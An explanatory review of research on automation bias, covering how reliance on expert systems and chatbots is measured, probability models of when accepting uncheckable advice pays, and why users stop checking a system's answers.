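# Automation bias: why people accept computer advice they cannot check, and what disclaimers and marketing claims do to that reliance

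## Expert systems, automation bias and how reliance is measured

Automation bias is people's tendency to use a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s, largely from studies of automated flight decks, and researchers have since applied it to medicine, the military, hiring and work with chatbots. It concerns decision-support systems, which are software that recommends a decision but leaves the final choice to a person.

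A person with unfamiliar symptoms might ask a chatbot what is wrong and whether to see a doctor. The chatbot names a condition and advises rest. Without medical training or test results, the person can accept or reject this advice but cannot check it. Bean and colleagues put members of the public in roughly this position, using ten clinical scenarios and a language model to consult. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that participants with a model identified the condition and chose the right next step less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Much of the drop in performance arose in the interaction between person and model, which is what research on reliance tries to measure.

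### Expert systems and chatbots as advisers

The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s, the decision-support systems that attracted most attention were expert systems, programs that gave the advice a human specialist would give. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes them as narrow by design. Engineers interviewed specialists at length and wrote down the specialists' knowledge, usually as explicit rules. Mycin, a medical program, used such rules to link symptoms to diseases and could prescribe treatment, but it had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms or why a treatment works. The rules in such systems often did not state the limits of their validity, so a doctor who gave Mycin a case outside its competence could not count on a warning.

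These systems typically had users who could judge their output. Digital Equipment Corporation used R1 to work out the parts and layout for orders of its VAX computers. The company's technical editors had configured orders themselves before R1 arrived, so they knew what a sound configuration looked like. R1 grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 and came to configure over 97% of VAX-11 orders. When someone reported a problem, a monitoring group traced it to its cause, such as a wrong component description or a missing rule, and a named person corrected it.

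Like an expert system, a present-day chatbot gives advice and is weak at the edge of its knowledge. Unlike an expert system, it has no fixed subject, and it produces answers from patterns in training text rather than from rules that a user could look up and dispute. Many people consult it because they do not know the subject. Blanchard and colleagues point out that hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, can be as fluent and confident as correct answers. It is less certain whether fluent language itself makes automation bias more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

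### What counts as automation bias

Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates the commission error with a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues staged in 1992. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A pilot commits an omission error when the aircraft drifts off its altitude on autopilot, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan.

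In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

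Despite its automation bias, the group with the aid did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for the group without it. It handled about eleven more events correctly when the aid was right and about six fewer when the aid was silent or wrong.

Complacency, which overlaps with automation bias, is usually defined as detecting a system's malfunctions less well than the same person would under manual control. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, tied complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as interpreting an ECG with computer help.

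Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias by how the user treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the user follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is at hand. In the strong form, the user knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard this as undue deference, in which the user treats the system's judgment as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the system.

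Their example of the weak form is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

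An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates the strong form of automation bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory one from the system. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the experts had given up a correct assessment.

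Those 38 cases may not show a bias. A pathologist who was unsure, and who had seen the system do well before, might sensibly have deferred. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant, because trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants. This reply is weak when applied to the pathology data, because it depends on sorting the cases by outcome, which no pathologist could know beforehand. Anyone who follows an adviser that is usually right will also sometimes give up a correct answer, and a probability model of advice quantifies this trade-off.

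Their other evidence is better. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The scoring system rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has generally done well. The officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case and sets that reason aside. Klingbeil and colleagues found something similar in a 2024 laboratory trust game. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to refuse to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

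Both forms require contrary evidence that the user could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues count information that a person with the expertise proper to the role could, with enough effort, recognize as contradictory. Evidence that would take the operator unreasonable effort to reach does not count. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction despite visible instrument readings that contradict it shows automation bias. If no contrary reading was available, the same mistake is not automation bias, even though the aircraft ends up in the same wrong place.

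That leaves the user, like the person asking about symptoms, with no usable evidence. Such a user can make a commission error, and be harmed by it, without being biased in either the weak or the strong sense. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. In practice, the line between users who can check an answer and users who cannot is blurred. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong information from an airline's chatbot, the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Any customer could have found it, but had little reason to look after getting an answer from the airline's own system.

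### Skepticism, verification, reliance, trust and adoption

Studies of advice often measure one step in how users respond and draw conclusions about another. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the advice changes what the user decides. A user can doubt an answer and act on it anyway, check it carefully against a source that contains the same mistake, or reject it without having found anything wrong.

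All eighteen studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning makes people follow a chatbot less, a reader usually cannot tell whether the people doubted it more, checked its answers more, or discounted everything it produced.

Whether one group checked a system's advice more than another can depend on how checking is measured. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, recorded how long participants spent on the underlying applicant information, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. At one level of that information, participants whom the researchers had made aware of system errors spent less time than the control group (121 seconds on average against 234) but clicked more often (33 times against 28). Results varied widely within each group, so these averages are weak evidence about the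 effect of awareness.

Reported trust, the attitude that people state on a questionnaire, is a separate measure and a poor guide to behavior. Skitka's students estimated that their monitoring aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions while accurate gauges were in front of them. Outside the laboratory, a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found that many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Reported satisfaction is also misleading. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people shopping for a car with a language-model search tool reported a better experience even when they made less accurate decisions.

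Adoption, the decision to use a system at all, comes before any of these. Digital Equipment Corporation nearly canceled R1 three times, which Bobrow and colleagues attributed to the term "expert system" because it encouraged very high expectations of a prototype that still made mistakes. Whether an editor should accept a particular configuration was a separate question. An experiment that shows advice to every participant leaves out the adoption decision, so it cannot show who would have chosen not to ask. A disclaimer might therefore stop some people from using a system without making the rest any less likely to follow its mistakes.

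### First answer, advice, final answer

Most measurements of reliance use the judge-advisor design. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits Sniezek and Buckley with introducing it to study consultation under controlled conditions. One person, the judge, makes a decision and may use or ignore a recommendation from an adviser, who is usually absent and unknown to the judge. In the version most relevant here, the judge answers once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and the difference between the two answers measures the advice's effect.

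When the answers are numbers, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150, the weight is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. Keeping the first guess gives 0 and adopting the advice in full gives 1. A final answer of 80 gives −0.2 because the person moved away from the advice, and 220 gives 1.2 because they moved past it.

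Judge-advisor studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which suggests that people favor their own judgment over someone else's. But the mean doesn't show how much individuals differ. It is 0.3 whether ten people each move three tenths of the way toward the advice or three adopt it outright and seven ignore it.

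Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the design with a language model. They had 400 people recruited online answer two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each first answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers asked for a first answer because showing advice alongside the question can artificially inflate overreliance among people who have no stake in the task.

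For the jars, measured reliance on the model depended heavily on what the researchers counted as reliance. If any movement toward the advice counted, people relied on it in 79.7% of trials. The figure fell to 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and to 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely. The formula can also give extreme values when the first guess and the advice are close together. One participant guessed 600, saw the advice 544 and changed the answer to 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such values.

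One limit of the design concerns advice people cannot check. Bo and colleagues left out factual questions that a person either knows or does not, because they wanted everyone to be able to reason toward an answer. A patient wondering about a drug interaction faces the kind of question they excluded. The patient could write down a first answer, but it may be only a guess, and giving up a guess hardly shows poor judgment.

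### Overreliance, underreliance and why agreement proves little

Weight of advice records movement and is silent on whether the movement was wise. For that, researchers need to know who was right. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and oneself when it is wrong. The count starts from cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree:

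| First answer | Advice | User keeps first answer | User switches to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different | Left out, or appropriate self-reliance | Left out, or overreliance |

Studies differ in how they treat the bottom row, where both the user and the system are wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) use measures that require either the user or the system to be right. On their reasoning questions, Bo and colleagues also count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance, arguing that the user gained nothing and would have learned more by persisting. Participants' first answers to those questions were right only 36.0% of the time, so such cases must have been common, and overreliance rates from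 the two approaches are not directly comparable.

The table yields two rates. The first is the share of right advice that the user adopts after initially being wrong, and the second is the share of wrong advice that the user resists. Suppose a user and a system disagree 100 times, and each is right in 50 cases. If the user switches to the system's answer in 40 of the cases where the system is right and 30 of the cases where it is wrong, the user has adopted 80% of the right advice and resisted 40% of the wrong advice.

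Bo and colleagues divide the adoption rate for right advice by the adoption rate for wrong advice, which here gives 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. A person who always switched would score 1, as would a person who decided by tossing a coin. A score above 1 reflects discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Another user might switch in all 50 cases where the system is right and in only 20 of the 50 where it is wrong. This user would score 2.5, despite switching 70 times, the same number as the first user. Both would therefore have the same switch fraction, a common measure that records only how often people change to the system's answer when they disagree with it.

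Agreement with a system is even weaker evidence of automation bias. A radiologist whose reading matches the system's in 95 of 100 cases may have reached the same 95 readings unaided. *Explain To Decide* notes that counting how often people follow correct advice cannot separate good judgment from a mere overlap of decisions. Bo and colleagues therefore dropped every case of initial agreement, about 13% of the reasoning answers. Even when users do defer, good judgment would produce a high rate of agreement with a system that is nearly always right. Evidence of bias has to come from cases where the system was wrong and the user had some basis for doubting it.

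Some researchers measure whether a person and a system together do better than the person alone, without examining individual decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this approach as outcome-oriented. On the reasoning questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, so the advice helped. Participants would have done slightly better by following the model every time, since its advice was right in about half of the cases. They would have reached 62.1% if they had settled every disagreement in favor of whichever side was right. Measuring only the overall improvement would miss that participants both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice.

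### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues documented in 2015, is the tendency to discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. It can also occur without a visible mistake. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites an experiment in which judges moved less toward the same information when it was labelled statistical than when it was labelled human. Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game found the opposite effect for an AI label, and in a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to beat a human one by a wide margin before they had used either. High initial expectations and a sharp loss of trust after an error would explain part of this conflict, but not why judges discounted advice simply because it was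 labelled statistical.

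## When accepting advice you cannot check pays

Whether it is better to defer to an adviser or discount it depends on how accurate the adviser is and on what the user can tell about a particular answer. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) worked this out with elementary probability in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* The paper dates from the late 1980s, when expert systems were a leading example of decision aids, and went online in 2013. They concluded that users who cannot tell good advice from bad would do better to accept all of it, or ignore all of it, than to weigh each recommendation.

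### How weighing advice can lower accuracy

Their example has an aid that is right in 70% of cases and a user who is right in 60% when working alone. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, with no sense of which ones are good. Considering the advice uses up time, so a user who rejects it must solve the problem in a hurry and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is then:

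accuracy = (aid's accuracy × share accepted) + (user's accuracy after rejecting × share rejected)

= 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

Accuracy would have been 0.70 if the user had always accepted the advice, and 0.60 if the user had never looked at it. In this equation, accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice accepted, and the user must accept two thirds of it just to match the 0.60 from never looking.

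The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 40%. If rejecting advice did not lower the user's accuracy, accepting half of it would give 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is better than ignoring the aid. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, studied people in roughly this position, since participants recorded an answer before they saw any advice. In four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm, first answers were right 66% to 73% of the time and the advice 73% to 81%. Accuracy rose after the advice in every task. Having a first answer to return to removes the penalty for looking at advice. Even so, a user who cannot tell good advice from bad would score highest by always accepting it from a more accurate adviser.

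### Telling right advice from wrong

A person can be less accurate than a system overall and still recognize some of its mistakes, like the loan officer who knows that the scoring data include too few gig workers. Lehner and colleagues therefore go too far when they say nobody should assume that people are even somewhat likelier to accept good advice than bad. They argue that this would mean assuming, before any work on the problem, that the weaker problem solver outperforms the stronger one.

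Their second equation allows for such a user by separating the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice:

accuracy = P(advice right and accepted) + u × P(advice right but rejected) + u × P(advice wrong and rejected)

Here u is the user's accuracy after rejecting advice, still 0.4. Suppose the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 + 0.084 + 0.084 = 0.658

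The result, about 0.66, is better than the unaided user's but worse than the 0.70 from always accepting. To do better than 0.70, the user must gain more right answers by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice. Right advice is more common than wrong advice (0.7 against 0.3), and a hurried user is more often wrong than right (0.6 against 0.4). So the user must reject wrong advice at more than (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.4) = 3.5 times the rate at which they reject right advice. In the example the ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, which is too low. The required ratio rises with the aid's accuracy, and would be 13.5 if the aid were right 90% of the time.

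Even a poor adviser can be worth consulting if the user is good at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice, accuracy is 0.68, higher than either achieves alone. Users can also gain by knowing their own limits. Someone who predicts correctly 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem, and consults an aid that is right 70% of the time only when they expect to fail, reaches an accuracy of 0.742, provided that the prediction takes no time. In a real case, described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with AI agents in 24 matches, and the teams did better than the people or the AI alone.

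People who cannot check an answer seem to have much less basis for deciding whether to accept it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw an answer without any explanation accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they rejected wrong answers only 1.16 times as often as right ones. Combining these rates with Lehner and colleagues' other numbers gives an accuracy of 0.59, slightly worse than ignoring the aid. This estimate is rough, because people might accept more answers from a system they knew to be right 70% of the time.

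*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) came close to testing the choice between always accepting advice and always ignoring it. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could search the web. Without AI help, they were right 68.9% of the time. When they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, they were right 73.5% of the time in one stage of the experiment and 72.3% in another. Simply following the estimate would have given 73.3%. Seeing the estimate improved participants' accuracy, but combining it with their own judgment was only about as accurate as following it every time.

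Dividing the work did better than either, with accuracy reaching 74.9% when the model decided the statements on which it was confident and people decided the rest. Hiding the model's estimate from people on the remaining statements made almost no difference (74.7%). People did contribute something, as they were right about 62% of the time on statements where the model's estimate was fifty-fifty. But the model's confidence was the useful guide to who should decide, and participants' own judgment of when to follow the model added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, the best division of labor would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the model.

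Sorting by confidence also discards valid answers, because a system's confidence scores can reflect its average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a system with a typical ability to separate valid answers from errors. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

Lehner and colleagues hoped users could do more to tell good advice from bad themselves. They cited an earlier experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance, and they suggested that aids flag cases with a lot of missing data. They explained that few aids did this because developers trying to get a product into use are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

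### When the user and the system make the same mistakes

The second equation assumes that a user who rejects advice is equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong. This assumption is doubtful when an expert system and its user draw on the same knowledge. Lehner and colleagues therefore tried an extreme case, in which the aid solves every problem the user would solve alone. When the aid is wrong, the user would be wrong too, so rejecting its advice never helps. Lehner and colleagues report that accuracy drops from 0.68 to 0.67 and call the effect small.

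The comparison contains two errors. The earlier result was 0.66, not 0.68. The more important error is that the new calculation assumes a user who would be right on 60% of all problems after rejecting advice, while the old one assumed 40%. With 60% and no correlation, accuracy would be 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.742. Correlation therefore lowers accuracy by about seven points, from 0.742 to 0.67, which leaves the user worse off than always accepting the advice. This strengthens the paper's suggestion that building aids to mimic human experts may be misguided.

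Overlap between the user's evidence and the system's does more harm if users don't notice it. Someone who reaches a conclusion from a textbook, and then hears the same conclusion from a system that relied on the same textbook, may count one piece of evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an ideal reasoner would allow for this and still add something to the system's answer, but that people who ignore the overlap do worse than the system alone once it is capable enough. In a related model, from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a weak system with largely redundant evidence can make its users less accurate than they were without it. The paper suggests withholding such a system's advice and letting a very strong system decide alone.

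In their data, however, the estimated overlap was small, and crowdworkers answering multiple-choice questions improved from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with an AI model. Workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the model's own 88.4%, largely because they rejected too much good advice. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule based on the workers' confidence and the model's accuracy on each question followed it in 92% and scored 87.7%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability, which the rule lacked, to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

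### What a warning would have to change

Lehner and colleagues' second equation can show what a warning would need to accomplish, though they did not discuss warnings. In a hypothetical case, the aid is right 70% of the time, and the user is right 40% of the time after rejecting its advice.

| Effect of the warning | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the user accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
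| The user becomes more cautious about all advice | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| The user rejects half of the wrong advice only | 100% | 50% | 0.76 |

General caution reduces the number of wrong answers the user follows from 30 in 100 to 24. This would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance, but the user ends up with six fewer right answers in every 100. How often real warnings have either effect has to be measured.

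What users do after rejecting advice matters just as much. If the cautious user in the second row took the rejected cases to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.74. Indiscriminate caution can therefore help when users then consult a better source, but it does harm when they can only guess.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user can also check an answer before deciding whether to accept it. As a simple rule, a check pays when

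chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version. In its model, the loss avoided depends on whether the user can produce a right answer after finding the error, and the effort of redoing the work is subtracted from the benefit. For example, discovering that a chatbot is wrong about a drug interaction is worth less to a patient who has no other way to find the right answer.

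A check that cannot find the error is not worth doing, however high the stakes. Rereading a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject is almost as useless. A check is also worthless if no result could change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which puts AI models in the position of the user, includes a case in which testing a source cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models ran the test anyway.

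*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. If there is an error, each minute at the start of a search has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, if the error rate exceeds 1 / (0.2 × 590), or about 0.85%. Below that rate, a well-informed worker would not check at all.

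### When effort makes deference rational

So far the user has deferred because the system is more accurate. Deference can be rational even when it is less accurate, if thinking independently takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against the benefit. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this idea into a rule for a fully informed user, who accepts advice when

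system's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (cost of effort / value at stake)

The value at stake is the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If 50 pence is at stake and the effort of working out the answer costs 5 pence, a person who would be right 75% of the time should accept advice from a system that is right only 65% of the time. They will make more mistakes, but avoiding those mistakes would take more effort than it was worth to them.

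In the accompanying experiment, 180 people classified distorted images under a time limit. Under ordinary payment, they accepted the AI's label without trying the task themselves in 50.5% of cases. A flat bonus for correct independent answers cut this to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some participants chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus. A bonus offered only when the AI's confidence was low reduced acceptance to 19.9% and raised accuracy to 65.3%. The overall differences are small, but on images where people tend to beat the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. As with the hypothetical warnings, reducing reliance helped only when it was targeted at the right cases.

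Accepting advice without checking it can be rational for the user but bad for the employer or the patient. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who are poor at finding errors may hand tasks over to AI and stop checking because this saves them effort, while the institution bears most of the loss. They illustrate the model with one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with AI, which cut the time by about a third. The AI alone got 14. A difference of two cases is weak evidence that the AI's help did harm, but the example shows how a user can save time while others bear the consequences of lower accuracy.

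### Where routine acceptance does harm

Always accepting is the best policy in Lehner and colleagues' example only because the aid is right more often than the user. A user who would be right 60% of the time alone might defer to a system because they believe it is right 70% of the time. If it is actually right 50% of the time, they lose ten right answers in every 100, and they are unlikely to discover this if they cannot check individual answers. Even a correct average accuracy figure may mislead, since it can come from easier cases than the user's own.

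The equations also give every error equal weight. Suppose that a system makes 30 errors in 100 cases, five of them grave, and a person makes 40, only one of them grave. If a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a grave one does 20, the system's errors do 125 units of harm and the person's do 59. Always accepting the system's advice then gives more right answers but more than twice the harm. This is a reason to treat some decisions separately. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that designers explore mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. By the checking rule, though, such a check helps only if the person making it has some way to find the error.

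Finally, the equations treat each decision as isolated, but the user can also learn from a check how far to trust later answers. A person who accepts everything and never learns the outcomes cannot notice that a system has become worse or fails on a certain kind of question. In Lijo's example, to justify no longer checking, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors before they could be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold.

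## Why users stop checking

Most people stop checking a system's answers long before they have checked hundreds of them. Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is that checking takes effort, and people turn their attention elsewhere when a system keeps being right. The second is that people expect a computer to be objective and competent, so they accept its advice without examining the reasons for it. Much of the evidence for both explanations also fits sensible deference, in which a user has judged, perhaps correctly, that checking is not worth the effort.

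### How attention drifts away from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review sets out the attention account as a sequence of steps. It begins with complacency potential, their term for a user's tendency to monitor a particular system less closely. High and consistent reliability increases this tendency, as do some of the user's attitudes, such as general confidence in technology. Whether the user actually neglects monitoring depends on the situation. A user who is tired or has several tasks to do at once takes attention away from the system that seems to need it least, and then checks fewer of the readings that could contradict the system, or checks them less carefully.

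When the system's advice is right, skipping the check does no harm and saves time. After many such experiences, users check even less. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, compare this process to "learned carelessness". If the advice is wrong and users find out, they trust the system less and check more. But a very reliable system rarely produces the failures that would restore their caution.

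The evidence that workload matters comes largely from simulated flight. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while also steering and managing fuel. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but they detected failures well when monitoring was their only task.

Skitka's flight experiment for NASA, published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999, also gave students competing tasks. Those with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events the aid failed to announce than those without one. Both groups had the same tracking task, so workload alone cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid had a reason to look at the gauges less, and they could use that attention for tracking instead.

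Skitka, Mosier and Burdick offered two possible reasons why students with the aid followed most of its wrong instructions. People may not look for other information, or they may look and then discount what they find. To tell which reason applies, an experimenter needs a record of what each person looked at.

### Not looking, discounting, and looking without taking in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) obtained such a record with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Their second experiment, reported more briefly in the 2010 paper, involved 88 engineering students. The students first practiced finding and repairing faults by hand for about four hours and had to pass a test to take part. An automated aid then diagnosed each fault and repaired it if the student confirmed the diagnosis. Each reading needed to check a diagnosis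 stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds.

The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. The last diagnosis was wrong for every student. Half of the students had seen five correct diagnoses before it, and the other half had seen 20. Some students in each half had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student confirmed or rejected the last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown.

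Eleven of the 88 students confirmed the wrong diagnosis:

| What the student did before confirming | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the readings needed for a check | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

The student in the bottom row could give no clear reason for the decision. The four in the middle row are more surprising, because they had carried out every step of a full check. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The students would have seen a standard flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right, so they may have read, or later remembered, the value they expected.

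The questionnaire cannot distinguish careless reading from faulty memory. But of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. The larger problem is that the analysis includes only eleven people, so two or three different decisions would have changed the proportions considerably. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly.

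Looking at contrary evidence without taking it in does not fit the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias. The user has not neglected the evidence, but cannot have overridden it without knowing what it showed. This behavior is also hard to explain as a rational way to save effort, because these students did most of the work of checking and gained nothing from it. They may have clicked mainly because the experimenters had told them to.

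### Seeing a system fail

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. Only two of those 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. Everyone had received the same spoken warning, so the difference came from seeing the failure.

Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail early on opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but their checking stayed near perfect throughout. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore not have shown that the failure was still affecting what the students did.

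The same data give much less support to the idea that people become careless when a system keeps being right. Students' trust ratings rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but their checking did not fall significantly over the two hours. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. Learned carelessness would produce the opposite pattern. Manzey and colleagues conclude that good and bad experiences both determined how much students checked, but their results show this only for bad ones. Two hours may be too short for good experiences to reduce checking, since people use real systems for months or years.

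A careful statistician would also change how much they checked in the light of experience. Suppose that a user starts with no idea how reliable a system is. A standard rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance that the next answer will be wrong as:

chance of error = (wrong answers so far + 1) / (all answers so far + 2)

After five right answers, the estimated chance of error is 1/7, or about 14%, and after 20 it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. If each check takes the same effort, checking could be worthwhile after five answers but not after 20. One early failure nearly doubles the estimates, to 2/8 (25%) and 2/23 (8.7%). A rational user would therefore check more after a failure and less after a long run of successes. The students checked more after a failure, but did not check less after a long run of successes.

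### Answers that are hard to check

Some answers are hard to check even for a person with nothing else to do, because the evidence is scattered or difficult to combine. Lyell and Coiera call this verification complexity. In their review, when people showed automation bias despite having only one task, that task mostly involved diagnosis and answers that were complicated to check. In the life-support simulation, students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, but for the most complex faults they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a clause in a lease may have a whole evening free, but to check the answer properly they would still have to find the relevant law, understand it and apply it to the lease.

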